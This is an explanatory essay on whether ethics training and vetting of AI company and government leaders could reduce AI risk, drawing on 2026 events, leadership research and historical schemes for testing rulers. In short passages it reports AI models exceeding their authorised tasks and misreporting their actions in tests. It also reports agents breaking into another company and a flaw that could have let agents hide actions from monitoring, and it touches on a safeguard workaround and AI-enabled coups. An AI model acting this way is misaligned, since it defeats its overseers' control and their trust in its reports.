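# Ethics Training and Vetting for the Leaders Who Control Powerful AI

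## How a leader's judgement becomes a risk of powerful AI

Ethics training and vetting for the people who control advanced artificial intelligence is a proposal for making the technology less dangerous. Its supporters worry that a system that works exactly as its makers intended can still do great harm if the person directing it is careless or badly mistaken, or wants power above all. Most technical research on AI safety instead concerns the systems themselves, for example whether a model follows its developers' instructions or helps a stranger write malicious code.

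A leader here is a person with the authority to decide how to build, release or use an advanced AI system. Leaders include company heads, board members, heads of government, ministers and senior commanders. Powerful AI means systems that match or exceed skilled humans at work that gives the user a large economic, political or military advantage. Ethics training is teaching meant to improve how a person notices, reasons about and acts on moral questions. Vetting means checking a person's record, traits or conduct before they take a post, and sometimes while they hold it. A check counts as vetting only if someone has the power to refuse or remove the person.

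### Who decides in 2026

Most of the recent examples come from two American companies, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that on 28 September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after its own researchers raised security concerns. In internal tests, the model had sometimes gone beyond the task its user had authorised and had sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). It had also become less likely to ease off when a task grew difficult, which users would have welcomed. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes the choice between a more persistent model and one that stays within its instructions.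 OpenAI's staff used their own standard to decide how much unauthorised behaviour was too much, and Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

OpenAI had also judged its own model earlier that month. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, met the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Britain's AI Security Institute also tested the model, but OpenAI both wrote the threshold and declared that the model had crossed it.

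Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a comparable choice on 30 November, when he postponed pretraining (the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of data) of the company's next flagship model from November to January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) summarises his essay, in which he said that he wanted stronger safeguards first and that no safety incident had caused the delay. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that he also kept the option of a longer delay if progress by January did not satisfy him.

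In August, OpenAI paused some of its work on models, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were solid enough for it to carry on, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Their situations differed, since OpenAI had just found that its Astra model might pose critical cybersecurity risks. Still, each company made the decision itself. A White House official said only that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plan to delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

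Government officials also decide who can use powerful AI, and their decisions sometimes take effect within hours. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a directive that barred it from giving any foreign national, including its own non-citizen employees, access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company saw no way to comply except to switch both models off for everyone, which it did that night. The department lifted the last of the restrictions on 30 June, according to DW. In the meantime, OpenAI agreed to offer its GPT-5.6 Sol model only to customers whom the Trump administration approved, as *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news" and wrote that the company had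 planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress, a think tank.

Who has the final say is disputed. In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited unnamed sources who said the White House now chose which companies could use the newest models. One of them expected future releases to need its explicit approval. A White House official told CNBC that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". The two accounts can be reconciled. On paper the companies decide, because President Trump's June executive order made government review before a release voluntary. But they have strong reason to comply with requests from a government that has just forced a competitor to withdraw its products.

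An institutional check is a rule or body, such as a court, a board, an audit or a required second signature, that limits what a leader can do regardless of the leader's character. OpenAI set one up in September 2024, when it gave a board committee the power to delay a model's release and left Altman off the committee, as described in Engadget's *OpenAI's new safety board has more power and no Sam Altman*. More may follow. On 3 December 2026 the White House announced deadlines agreed with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX under an AI safety accord. The companies are to hire an outside auditor by the end of December and "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). "Will aim" is a weak commitment. A company can also repeal checks that it imposes on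 itself. Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outran its ability to control them, but it rolled that promise back in February 2026.

### Four kinds of failure

Harm from a leader's judgement can come about in at least four ways, and they call for different remedies.

A reckless leader knows of a serious danger to other people, or could easily find out about it, and goes ahead without reasonable precautions. Events in 2026 led to an accusation of this kind, but it has not been proven. The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputes the report and says that the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Even if the report was right, the charge of recklessness would depend on who took over the team's work and whether anyone listened to them.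 OpenAI's pauses in August and September are also some evidence against the view that its leaders simply do not care. Still, some employees of Anthropic and OpenAI fear that executives will put profit before safety, according to an Axios investigation relayed in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports*.

In a second case, a leader uses AI to seize power or to keep it unlawfully. This case is hypothetical because it depends on systems far more capable than those of 2025. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes a head of state who presses for military AI systems that put his commands first, despite the legal limits on his office. Once such systems have replaced enough soldiers, he no longer needs many people to cooperate. The scenario requires something close to obedient AI, meaning a system that refuses few or none of its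 controller's instructions on moral or legal grounds.

Other leaders think hard about what is right, mean well, and still get it wrong. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in early 2026 shows how this can happen. The Pentagon wanted contracts that let it use AI models "for any lawful purpose". Anthropic refused to sign without exemptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. Some of the motives may have been political, but both sides could have been sincere. Officials might believe that elected governments, not their suppliers, should decide what the armed forces may do within the law. Anthropic's leaders might believe that some uses are wrong even when they are legal. If both sides were sincere, at least one made a serious moral mistake in good faith.

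The fourth failure is missing information, which can lead even a leader of good character and sound reasoning to decide badly. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then began a broad review of its models' activity and has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Whoever approved the agents' work presumably did not know that they would behave this way and, in some cases, did not learn for weeks that they had. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI systems for safety, also found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring, so reports to its leaders could have left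 those actions out.

Anthropic made a similar accusation against the government over the June directive. The company said that officials had reacted to a narrow method of getting around Fable 5's safeguards, and that the same method would probably draw similar abilities out of other models on the market. The directive gave no specific details of the security concern, so an outsider cannot easily judge who was misinformed.

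The four kinds overlap. Davidson and his co-authors list several motives that might lead someone to seize power, including the belief that a global catastrophe will follow if he does not. A leader who acted on that belief might be abusing his office and making a sincere moral error at the same time. He might also have bad information about how likely the catastrophe was.

### What training and vetting could reach

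Ethics training is a plausible remedy for moral error and for the inattention that often comes before it. An executive who has never asked who bears the risk of an early release might decide differently once taught to ask. But to correct a moral error, a teacher must know which side is wrong, and, as the Pentagon dispute shows, thoughtful people disagree on the questions that matter most. Teachers can more safely promise to improve how a leader reasons, including which objections and whose interests she considers, than to give her the right answers.

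Training looks much less promising for a leader who already knows he is endangering people or grabbing power. Vetting is meant to keep such a person out of office. His recklessness or abuse may show before he reaches high office, in how he has treated subordinates or handled earlier warnings. It may also be linked to what psychologists call dark traits: narcissism, Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people coldly for one's own ends), psychopathy and sadism. Everyone has these traits to some degree, so a test would have to look for high levels. *Risks from malevolent actors*, a page by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, summarises an essay in which David Althaus and Tobias Baumann argue for better measures of these traits. With such measures, institutions could make "non-malevolence" a condition of political office or of influence over powerful new technologies.

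A sincere, conscientious leader with mistaken values would pass that kind of test and probably impress the examiners. So vetting and ethics training are both poorly suited to stopping someone who seizes power to save the world. He may have no dark traits to detect, and he may already have done a great deal of moral reasoning.

Neither ethics training nor vetting supplies the facts a leader is missing. If a model misreports its own actions, as GPT-6.1 Astra did in some tests, even a wise executive who relies on its report will be misinformed. Character has some indirect influence, since a leader who punishes people for bringing bad news will soon hear less of it. But leaders depend mostly on monitoring, audits and honest models for accurate information.

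### Four links from a course or a test to a better outcome

Even if a particular course improves moral judgement, or a particular test detects dangerous people, the world benefits only if four further steps also succeed.

First, the right people must take the course or the test, and they include more than chief executives. In the Astra case, researchers raised the alarm and the head of safety systems explained the decision in public. In June, the people who made the key decisions worked for the Commerce Department and the White House. A scheme that covered only the heads of AI companies would have missed them.

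The effect of ethics training and vetting must also last while a leader is in office. Training can lose its effect under pressure, and a person who was harmless when examiners vetted him can change once he has power.

Third, the leader needs real discretion at the moment of decision. Amodei had some in November, when he delayed a training run though no law required him to. Altman had less in June, when the government asked for a restricted launch and his company had wanted an open one.

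Finally, the changed decision has to change the outcome. Amodei acknowledged that smaller-scale research continued inside Anthropic during its delay and would recover part of the lost time. Other companies can also keep working during a pause.

These links multiply. Give each one a number between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to hold, assuming that the links before it have held. The share of the hoped-for benefit that survives, on average, is the product of the four. With invented figures of 0.5 for every link, the calculation is

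0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625

or about 6% of the benefit. No one has measured these numbers for AI leaders, and the only purpose of the example is to show how quickly moderate doubts add up. At 0.8 for each link, which sounds like confidence, about 41% survives. Three links at 0.9 and one at 0.05 leave less than 4%, so excellent teaching cannot rescue a scheme whose graduates have no discretion. It also follows that a given improvement, say an extra 0.1, is worth most at the weakest link.

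Even six per cent of the benefit may be worthwhile if the harm to be prevented is a catastrophe and the course takes a few days of an executive's time. But the calculation is too favourable to the proposal in one respect. It multiplies positive numbers, so its result can never be negative, even though a real scheme can do harm. A test may turn away a good candidate and leave the post to a worse one, and a course may teach a manipulative leader to sound principled.

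## The argument that leaders' character matters enough to act on

Because a course or a test can do harm, its supporters need to show that leaders' character matters enough to justify the risk. The fullest attempt is by Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*. They have in mind people with very high levels of at least some dark traits, as they believe Hitler, Mao and Stalin had. Set out as premises, the argument runs:

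1. Individual leaders change outcomes.
2. People with dangerous traits reach high office more often than chance would put them there.
3. Powerful AI raises the damage these people can do and may make it permanent.
4. Others can identify such people in time, or improve them.

The argument would fail if leaders made no difference, or if nobody could tell a dangerous candidate from a safe one and training changed no one. It depends less on how often dangerous people gain high office. Even a lottery would sometimes pick a dangerous person, and with powerful enough technology, a single such leader might cause severe harm.

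Althaus and Baumann admit that the history of dictators cannot establish that cruel personalities cause atrocities. Political instability may both lead to atrocities and favour rivals who are willing to betray and murder one another, in which case the winner's cruelty is partly a symptom of the instability. Historians may also look harder for signs of cruelty in leaders who did great harm. Althaus and Baumann also concede that extremist ideologies have plausibly mattered much more than anyone's personality.

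Althaus and Baumann think personality deserves attention, partly because it gets less than other causes. Tens of millions of people already work against dangerous ideologies or for political stability. They also point to Khrushchev and Gorbachev, who broadly shared Stalin's ideology but did much less harm. That comparison offers some support, but both men took over a state that Stalin had already built by force, so their circumstances differed as well as their personalities. Althaus and Baumann themselves call the evidence that malevolent leaders increase extremism, war and similar risks "fairly weak".

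### What happened when leaders died

Comparing countries under good and bad leaders would not settle whether leaders matter, because events also affect who leads. Voters tend to re-elect a government during a boom, for example, and high growth makes coups less likely. In *Do Leaders Matter?*, Jones and Olken (2005) avoided this problem by studying national leaders who died in office of illness or in an accident, since such deaths can happen in a boom or a recession.

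They collected data on 1,108 leaders in 130 countries between 1945 and 2000. They left out assassinations, since a killer may be responding to the country's troubles. For 57 of the remaining deaths, they had enough data to compare average economic growth in the five years before with the five years after, excluding the year of the death.

Good leaders die as well as bad ones, so if leaders affect growth, it should rise after some deaths and fall after others. The average change was almost zero. Jones and Olken tested whether growth varied more than usual around a leader's death, and found that the variance of the change (a measure of how widely it is spread) was 31% larger than ordinary ups and downs would produce.

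That figure gives an estimate of how much leaders matter. Suppose a country's growth each year depends on a fixed national level, the quality of its leader and random noise. Let θ be the effect on growth of a leader who is one standard deviation better than average, σ the standard deviation of the noise, and T the number of years in each period. If each new leader's quality is unrelated to the last one's, then the ratio of the actual variance to the variance from noise alone is

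J = 1 + Tθ²/σ²

Jones and Olken found J = 1.312. With T = 5 and σ = 0.060, this gives

θ = 0.060 × √(0.312 / 5) ≈ 0.015

or about 1.5 percentage points of growth a year. Over ten years, that would make a country roughly 16% richer than it would otherwise have been. If successive leaders tend to resemble each other, the true effect is larger.

The effect came from autocracies, where the estimate rose to 2.1 points a year. It appeared strongest where the autocrat faced no political parties or legislature. Jones and Olken detected no effect in democracies. As a check, they treated each death as if it had happened five or six years earlier, and the unusual swings disappeared.

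This is good evidence that some leaders change outcomes, but "quality" covers anything about a leader that affects growth, including competence and economic beliefs. Samora Machel of Mozambique nationalised all private land, and growth averaged −7.7% a year during his rule and 2.4% after his death in an air crash. His policies followed from his politics, and a test for sadism might have found nothing. Jones and Olken also found no unusual changes in wars after leaders died, although wars are rare enough that their method could easily have missed an effect. War and mass killing are closer to what Althaus and Baumann fear than slow growth is.

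Identifying which leaders were good is also much harder. In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings (2020) estimated each leader's own contribution to growth and found that few were statistically significant. If economists with decades of data cannot reliably identify good leaders, a selection panel should be modest about its ability to predict who will be one. Character might be easier to judge than economic skill, but that needs separate evidence.

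### Dark traits among people who lead

Much of the popular belief in psychopathic bosses goes back to a small body of research. In *Corporate Psychopathy*, Babiak, Neumann and Hare (2010) studied 203 people whom seven American companies had picked for management training, most of them already managers or executives. Babiak, a consultant to the companies, scored each person on a checklist of psychopathic traits that runs from 0 to 40. Eight people (3.9%) scored 30 or more, the threshold researchers commonly use for psychopathy.

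The researchers converted the managers' scores to a shorter checklist to compare them with the public. About 3% of the managers passed the equivalent threshold, against 0.2% of a community sample. Yet the managers' average score was slightly lower, at 2.17 out of 24 against 2.67, because most of them showed hardly any psychopathic traits.

The fifteenfold difference at the top therefore rests on about six people. Even if the sample had been random, a result of 3.9% would be compatible with a true share between about 2% and 8%. It was not random, and Babiak was the only rater. Psychopathy scores in the sample were unrelated to rank, which doesn't fit well with the idea that these traits help people get promoted. Colleagues rated high scorers as better communicators but much worse team players. High scorers also got poorer appraisals from their bosses, though some companies still saw them as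 future leaders.

*Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (Landay, Harms and Credé, 2019) drew on far more data, combining 92 samples in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies. It found that people with psychopathic tendencies were slightly more likely to become leaders and slightly less effective as leaders. Credé told Iowa State University (2018) that he and his colleagues had found "nothing to suggest every executive suite is staffed by psychopaths". In a plain-language summary, Landay and Harms nevertheless conclude that organisations are failing to screen out dangerous men at all. The data suggest that selection does not work against these traits on average, but an average cannot show whether organisations screen out the few most extreme candidates.

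Lilienfeld, Latzman, Watts and colleagues (2014) surveyed 3,387 people for *Correlates of psychopathic personality traits in everyday life* and found a weak correlation, 0.13, between psychopathic traits and the number of leadership positions a person had held. The traits account for less than 2% of the variation in positions held. The correlation was 0.15 for fearless dominance, which is roughly social boldness, and only 0.05 for coldheartedness, which sounds more dangerous in a leader.

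Small correlations can still matter at the extremes. Suppose that dark traits and success in reaching high office both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.13. Call a person's traits extreme if they are in the top 1% of the population. The share of extreme people then grows as the post becomes harder to reach:

| How selective the post is | Share of holders with extreme traits |
|---|---|
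| Chosen by lottery | 1% |
| Top 1 in 100 people | 2.3% |
| Top 1 in 1,000 | 2.8% |
| Top 1 in 1,000,000 | 4.5% |

In every row, fewer than 5% of the holders are extreme. But one dangerous leader in a group is enough to cause harm. If 20 people hold these posts and each has a 3% chance of being extreme, the chance that at least one is extreme is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46%. If each has a 1% chance, it is about 18%.

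These figures illustrate the logic and are not estimates for AI companies or governments. Babiak's scores did not follow a bell curve, and a correlation found among ordinary people may not hold at the very top. It might even reverse, since Landay and Harms suspect that moderate psychopathic tendencies suit a leader better than very high ones. Nearly everyone in the top 1% is also far less dangerous than Stalin. It is plausible that dangerous people are over-represented in high office, but there is little evidence for it and the excess is probably modest.

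### What powerful AI adds

Most of the argument's urgency comes from AI. Althaus and Baumann expect a leader with strong dark traits to take more risks, and so to ignore warning signs and skip precautions while building a powerful system. The system is then more likely not to do what its makers intended. They also expect such a leader to make threats more readily and to be less interested in peaceful bargaining.

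Their worst case, however, involves AI that works properly. They imagine Hitler or Stalin controlling an AI system that can do whatever a human can and reliably serves his aims. He also has the technology to copy his mind onto a computer, so he never has to die. He might then rule the world permanently, with nobody left to restrain his cruelty.

Until now, death has limited how long any one ruler can do damage. China's economy grew by 1.7% a year under Mao and by 5.9% a year after he died, according to Jones and Olken's figures. That limit would disappear if a ruler did not die, or if his AI systems kept enforcing his wishes after his death.

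Copying minds remains speculative, as Althaus and Baumann acknowledge about their scenarios generally. But their point about recklessness doesn't depend on that technology and applies to any project where one person can overrule a warning. Their worst case also implies that as technical safety research makes AI better at doing what its controller wants, the outcome depends more on the controller's goals.

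Vetting is justified only if someone can recognise a dangerous person, and unaided judgement has a poor record. Althaus and Baumann recall that Churchill thought Chamberlain had been wrong to trust Hitler, then added, "I don't think that I am wrong about Stalin". They argue that a trusted test would help even where many people already had suspicions, because without objective evidence, others can dismiss an accusation as slander and the accuser may face reprisals. Such evidence would let everyone know that the person was dangerous, and know that everyone else knew it too.

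No reliable test for malevolence exists yet, since clever candidates can lie in the interviews and questionnaires that psychologists now use. Althaus and Baumann warn that a government could use a better test to label its opponents psychopaths. They also know of no established treatment for malevolence, so training is unlikely to help with malevolent leaders. Their argument therefore supports research into better tests more strongly than it supports screening people with today's tests.

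### Designing for bad rulers

Several political thinkers would object to this focus on leaders' character. They argue that rulers will often be bad, so people should write the rules on that assumption instead of trying to find better rulers.

The Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in his 1741 essay *Of the Independency of Parliament* that anyone who designs a constitution should suppose every man to be "a knave" who pursues only his private interest. Hume did not think that all men were knaves, and he found it strange that a maxim could be true in politics and false in fact. He explained that concern for his reputation restrains a man who acts alone, but a member of a party can count on his own side's approval for whatever he does in its interest.

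James Madison applied similar reasoning in *Federalist 51* (1788), an essay defending the proposed American constitution. "If men were angels, no government would be necessary," he wrote. Since they are not, he argued, the constitution must give each branch of government the means and a personal motive to resist the others. Voters provide the main control over the government, and this rivalry between branches provides a second. The design makes use of ambitious people, so a selection process that let only meek ones through might weaken it.

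In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper blamed Plato for making "Who should rule?" the central question of politics. If the answer is "the wise" or "the good", it becomes tempting to give them unlimited power. He wanted to ask instead how to organise institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers cannot do too much damage. He thought rulers had rarely been above average, morally or intellectually. He also distrusted official schemes for choosing future leaders, because people in authority tend to favour those who obey them.

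The objection has force in the case of AI. A board that can block a release will restrain a reckless chief executive even if no psychologist noticed his recklessness. It can also restrain a sincere leader with mistaken values who would pass a test for dark traits. Jones and Olken's results also fit the objection, since they found that leaders had large effects where they faced few limits and no detectable effects in democracies.

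Madison thought that leaders' character mattered even when checks were in place. In *Federalist 57*, he wrote that a constitution should first aim to obtain rulers with the most wisdom and virtue, and should then take "the most effectual precautions for keeping them virtuous" in office. For members of the House of Representatives, these precautions included holding frequent elections and making members live under the laws they passed. Popper also wanted societies to try to get the best leaders while preparing for the worst. He compared institutions to fortresses, which need good people inside them as well as a good design.

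Choosing leaders of good character and maintaining checks on them both reduce risk. Suppose that 3% of leaders are dangerous and that the checks on them fail one time in ten. The chance that a new leader is dangerous and unrestrained is then 0.3%, and halving either number halves that chance. How often the checks fail also depends partly on the leader. A chief executive who can fill the board with friends makes the board more likely to fail as a check, and a company can drop a promise that restrains it, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause training.

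Still, *Federalist 57* supports vetting only indirectly. Madison expected voters to find virtuous representatives, and he did not propose that officials examine anyone's personality. Vetting could also lead people to watch a leader less closely once an examiner has declared him safe. They would then lose some of the protection that Hume and Popper wanted while relying on a test that is sometimes wrong.

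### The people below the leader

Even if individual character matters, chief executives may not be the right people to worry about. In Brookings' *Researchers United?*, a venture capitalist argues that much of the power at AI companies lies with their technical staff. Very few people can extend what the best models do. One technologist told the writer that perhaps 100 people knew how to build a state-of-the-art model, though the number has since grown. Standout researchers receive $5 million or more a year, and losing too many of them could destroy a company. Executives therefore have to listen when staff oppose a military contract or demand a new oversight body.

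The writer also expects staff to use this power well. They have less ego invested in past decisions than their bosses do and less reason to put the share price first, and they may spot flaws in a system sooner. If this is right, a programme that trains and vets only chief executives is aimed at the wrong people, and it might do more good by teaching researchers how to raise concerns together.

In one of the Brookings writer's own examples, however, employees at OpenAI used their power, rightly or wrongly, to defeat the board that was supposed to check the chief executive. After the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, employees threatened to leave en masse, and the company brought him back. The writer also concedes that no single employee may be able to stop a risky release. Leaders control the budgets, which can reach billions of dollars for a single model, and when someone resigns in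 protest, the company can hire a replacement.

Staff also need time to organise, and leaders have the most discretion when events move fast. OpenAI's researchers had time to raise their concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra before its planned release. Anthropic's staff had only a few hours in June between the Commerce Department's order and the shutdown, too little time to organise a petition. Whoever has authority at the time makes a decision that quick, and others may have no chance to correct a bad one.

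The June order also shows a limit of this reply. Anthropic's executives had little choice that evening, so their character probably mattered less than that of the officials who decided what to order and when to send it. An organisation can also agree in advance what it will do in an emergency, which leaves less to the temperament of the person in charge. The speed of events therefore gives the most reason to vet people who can start something drastic at short notice, who will not always have the most senior titles.

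## Earlier schemes for educating and testing rulers

States and philosophers have worked for about 2,400 years on how to check the character of people who can act drastically at short notice. Athens and imperial China examined their officials for centuries, while other schemes, including Plato's, were never put into practice. None produced data that would satisfy a modern psychologist, but the surviving texts describe in some detail who tested whom, what the tests covered, and what candidates lost by failing.

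### Athens: questions before office, an audit after it

Democratic Athens chose most of its officials by lot, so it could not rely on voters to keep bad ones out. Every official, elected or chosen by lot, therefore had to pass a scrutiny called the dokimasia before taking office. The fullest account is in the *Constitution of the Athenians*, which Aristotle or one of his students wrote in the fourth century BC.

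The nine archons, the traditional chief magistrates of Athens, went through vetting twice, first before the Council of Five Hundred and then before a jury. The examiner asked each man to name his parents and grandfathers and to say where his family's shrines and tomb were. He then asked whether the man treated his parents well, paid his taxes and had served on the military expeditions required of him. The candidate called witnesses to support his answers. The examiner then asked whether anyone wished to accuse him. If somebody did, both sides spoke before the vote.

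None of these questions concerns competence, and only the one about parents comes close to asking about private character. Their advantage was that relatives and neighbours could check the answers. An accuser could also raise wider matters. In a speech Lysias wrote against a man called Philon, the speaker says Philon sat out the civil war of 404–403 BC, and that Philon's mother paid someone else to bury her because she did not trust her son to do it. The result of the vote is unknown.

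An Athenian candidate who failed the vetting lost the post. The Athenians changed the procedure as they found weaknesses in it. At first a rejection by the Council was final, but later a candidate could appeal to a jury. When no accuser came forward, a single person used to cast the vote. Later everyone had to vote, in case an unprincipled candidate had got rid of his accusers.

At the end of his term, every official faced an audit, the euthyna, and submitted his accounts to ten auditors, also chosen by lot. If a jury found that he had embezzled money or taken bribes, he had to pay ten times the sum. Even if he passed, an examiner from each of the city's ten tribes sat in public during market hours for three more days, and anyone could give an examiner a written charge against him and propose a penalty. If the examiner found the charge convincing, he sent it on towards a court.

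The classicist Athanasios Efstathiou describes the euthyna as a means of discouraging officials from amassing power. According to *Dangerous Counsel*, a study of accountability in ancient Greece, the orator Aeschines boasted that no one who had taken part in Athenian public affairs was "unaccountable." He exaggerated, since jurors never had to account for their verdicts.

Fear of punishment for failure also led Nicias and other Athenian generals to make poor decisions in the field, according to HistoryNet. In 413 BC Nicias refused to withdraw his failing army from Syracuse. The historian Thucydides reports that Nicias would rather die at the enemy's hands than be condemned unjustly at home, though he also still hoped that the city would surrender. The Syracusans destroyed the army and executed him. An audit that punishes honest failure as harshly as theft gives a leader a reason to continue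 a failing plan.

### Plato's guardians

In Plato's *Republic*, written around 375 BC, Socrates describes an imaginary city whose rulers, the guardians, are tested from childhood. The tests are based on a theory about how people lose true beliefs. Socrates argues that nobody gives one up willingly. People lose a true belief when they are argued out of it or forget it over time, when pain forces them to abandon it, or when pleasure or fear bewitches them.

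Guardians must believe above all that they should do whatever is best for the city, so the testers set children tasks in which they might easily forget this or be talked out of it. The testers also put the children through hard labour, pain and contests. They expose them to frightening things and then to pleasures, much as a trainer leads a colt into a noisy place to see whether it shies. Those who hold firm as children, as youths and as adults become rulers, and the city rejects the rest.

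The education of rulers in Plato's *Republic* takes decades. Children learn through play, because Socrates thinks nothing learned under compulsion stays in the mind. At about twenty, the most promising begin to connect their separate studies into a whole. At thirty, the best start five years of dialectic, philosophical reasoning by question and answer. They then spend fifteen years in military commands and junior offices, where their seniors watch whether they resist temptation. Those who pass every stage, women as well as men, take turns ruling from age fifty.

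Plato delays dialectic because he thinks it can corrupt people who start too young. A young man has learned from his city what is honourable, but a clever questioner refutes every definition he offers, until he decides that honourable things are no better than shameful ones. Socrates compares him to an adopted son who discovers that his parents are not his own. The son stops respecting them, cannot find his real parents, and starts listening to flatterers. Ethics training for leaders could go wrong in the same way if a course taught an executive to refute every moral rule and left him with nothing he found more convincing.

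Nobody has run this scheme, so it has no results to judge. Plato himself did not fully trust it. When his companion Glaucon says that the guardians have surely had a good education, Socrates replies that they cannot properly claim that. He adds a safeguard that would work even on guardians of middling character. They may own only necessities, may not touch gold or silver, and must live in houses that anyone can enter, on a wage that leaves no surplus. He says that if they had their own land and money, they would become the citizens' enemies instead of their helpers.

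Each generation of guardians also trains and selects the next. If one generation misjudged what good character is, it would probably choose successors who shared the mistake, and nobody outside the group would have the authority to correct it.

### Kautilya's secret temptations

Candidates in Athens could prepare answers to their examiners' questions, but the *Arthashastra*, an Indian manual of statecraft, describes a test that the candidate does not know he is taking. Tradition identifies its author, Kautilya, as a royal minister of the fourth century BC, though many scholars date the text several centuries later. In the test, the king, with his prime minister and high priest, sends secret agents to tempt each minister into treason in four ways.

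| Temptation | How the agents approach the minister | Post for those who refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Piety | A priest, dismissed for disobeying an order that he considers impious, has them say that the king is unrighteous and that everyone wants to replace him | Civil and criminal courts |
| Money | On behalf of a dismissed army commander, they offer great wealth for murdering the king | Revenue collector or chamberlain |
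| Desire | A woman disguised as an ascetic says that the queen loves him and has arranged a meeting | Royal pleasure grounds |
| Fear | The king arrests ministers who planned a voyage together, and a supposed fellow prisoner urges them to kill him | Service close to the king |

Ministers who refuse all four proposals can become the king's chief advisers. Those who fail have agreed to kill the king, but their only penalty is being sent to work in mines, forests or factories.

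Kautilya's scheme has an advantage over interviews and questionnaires because his agents observe what a minister does when he thinks the offer is real. But they observe only whether he is loyal. In the first test, a minister counts as pure if he refuses to help remove an unrighteous king, even if the king really is unrighteous. A man with a strong conscience might well fail. Ministers would also eventually learn of the practice and then refuse every such offer, real or staged. That might protect the king from plots, but he would learn little about his ministers.

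Kautilya attributes the basic scheme to earlier teachers but objects that a king should never use himself or his queen as bait, or corrupt the pure "like water with poison". He warns that a steadfast mind, once disturbed in this way, may never return to its original state. He recommends that the agents build their temptations around someone or something else.

Some invented numbers illustrate his worry. Suppose that 4 of a king's 100 ministers would betray him, and the tests expose 3, whom he dismisses. If being tested also turns 3 honest ministers against him, he still has 4 disloyal ministers. No record survives of how often any king used the method or what resulted.

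Kautilya expected moral effort from the king too. His list of contents for the first book of the *Arthashastra* puts restraint of the senses and the company of older people before the testing of ministers. But while ministers are secretly tempted and can be sent to the mines if they fail, the king faces neither the test nor the punishment.

### The Chinese examinations

At first, Chinese rulers tried to select officials directly for virtue. From 134 BC, the Han dynasty required regional governors to recommend men who were "filial and incorrupt". In the third century AD, a later dynasty appointed local assessors to grade candidates by character and talent. Powerful families came to control the grading, and their sons received most of the high grades. The Sui dynasty abandoned the system and introduced written examinations in about 605. The examinations lasted, with some interruptions, until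 1905.

To make marking fair, officials under the Song dynasty (960–1279) covered the candidates' names and had clerks copy out every paper so that examiners could not recognise the handwriting. In later centuries, candidates took local, provincial and national examinations in turn, and the emperor nominally presided over the last of these. They wrote mainly about the Confucian classics, which deal at length with right conduct and good government. In 1313, the state made the commentaries of the philosopher Zhu Xi the standard interpretation. Men who failed could try again, and some kept trying for decades.

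Success required a good memory, a polished style and a thorough grasp of the approved interpretation. It also required years of study, which favoured families who could afford tutors. The examinations limited the power of noble birth and gave officials across a huge empire a common education in moral ideas. But a candidate could write well about honesty without being honest. Covering the names made this problem worse, because examiners could not consider how the writer had behaved.

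Two sixteenth-century officials illustrate this. Yan Song passed the highest examination in 1505, became the Jiajing emperor's most powerful minister, and is remembered in China as notoriously corrupt. Hai Rui, who never passed an examination above the provincial level, sent the same emperor a written rebuke in the mid-1560s for neglecting his duties, and was imprisoned. According to the traditional story, he had bought his own coffin before sending it. Two cases cannot show that the examinations failed to favour virtue on average. Testing this would require comparing the later conduct of men who narrowly passed with that of men who narrowly failed, but most of those who failed never held an office in which they could be corrupt.

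The first Ming emperor suspended the civil service examinations in 1373, complaining that the men who passed could write but not govern. He went back to choosing officials by recommendation for about a decade, then restored the examinations.

### Tutors to real rulers

Reformers could not use an examination to keep a hereditary ruler from power, so they could only try to teach him. Plato had a chance to do so in 367 BC, when Dionysius II had just inherited power in Syracuse. Dion, a relative of Dionysius, hoped that philosophy would improve the young man and persuaded Plato to come. The main source is the *Seventh Letter*, though scholars disagree about whether Plato wrote it. According to the letter, rivals at court accused Dion of plotting, and Dionysius exiled him within months.

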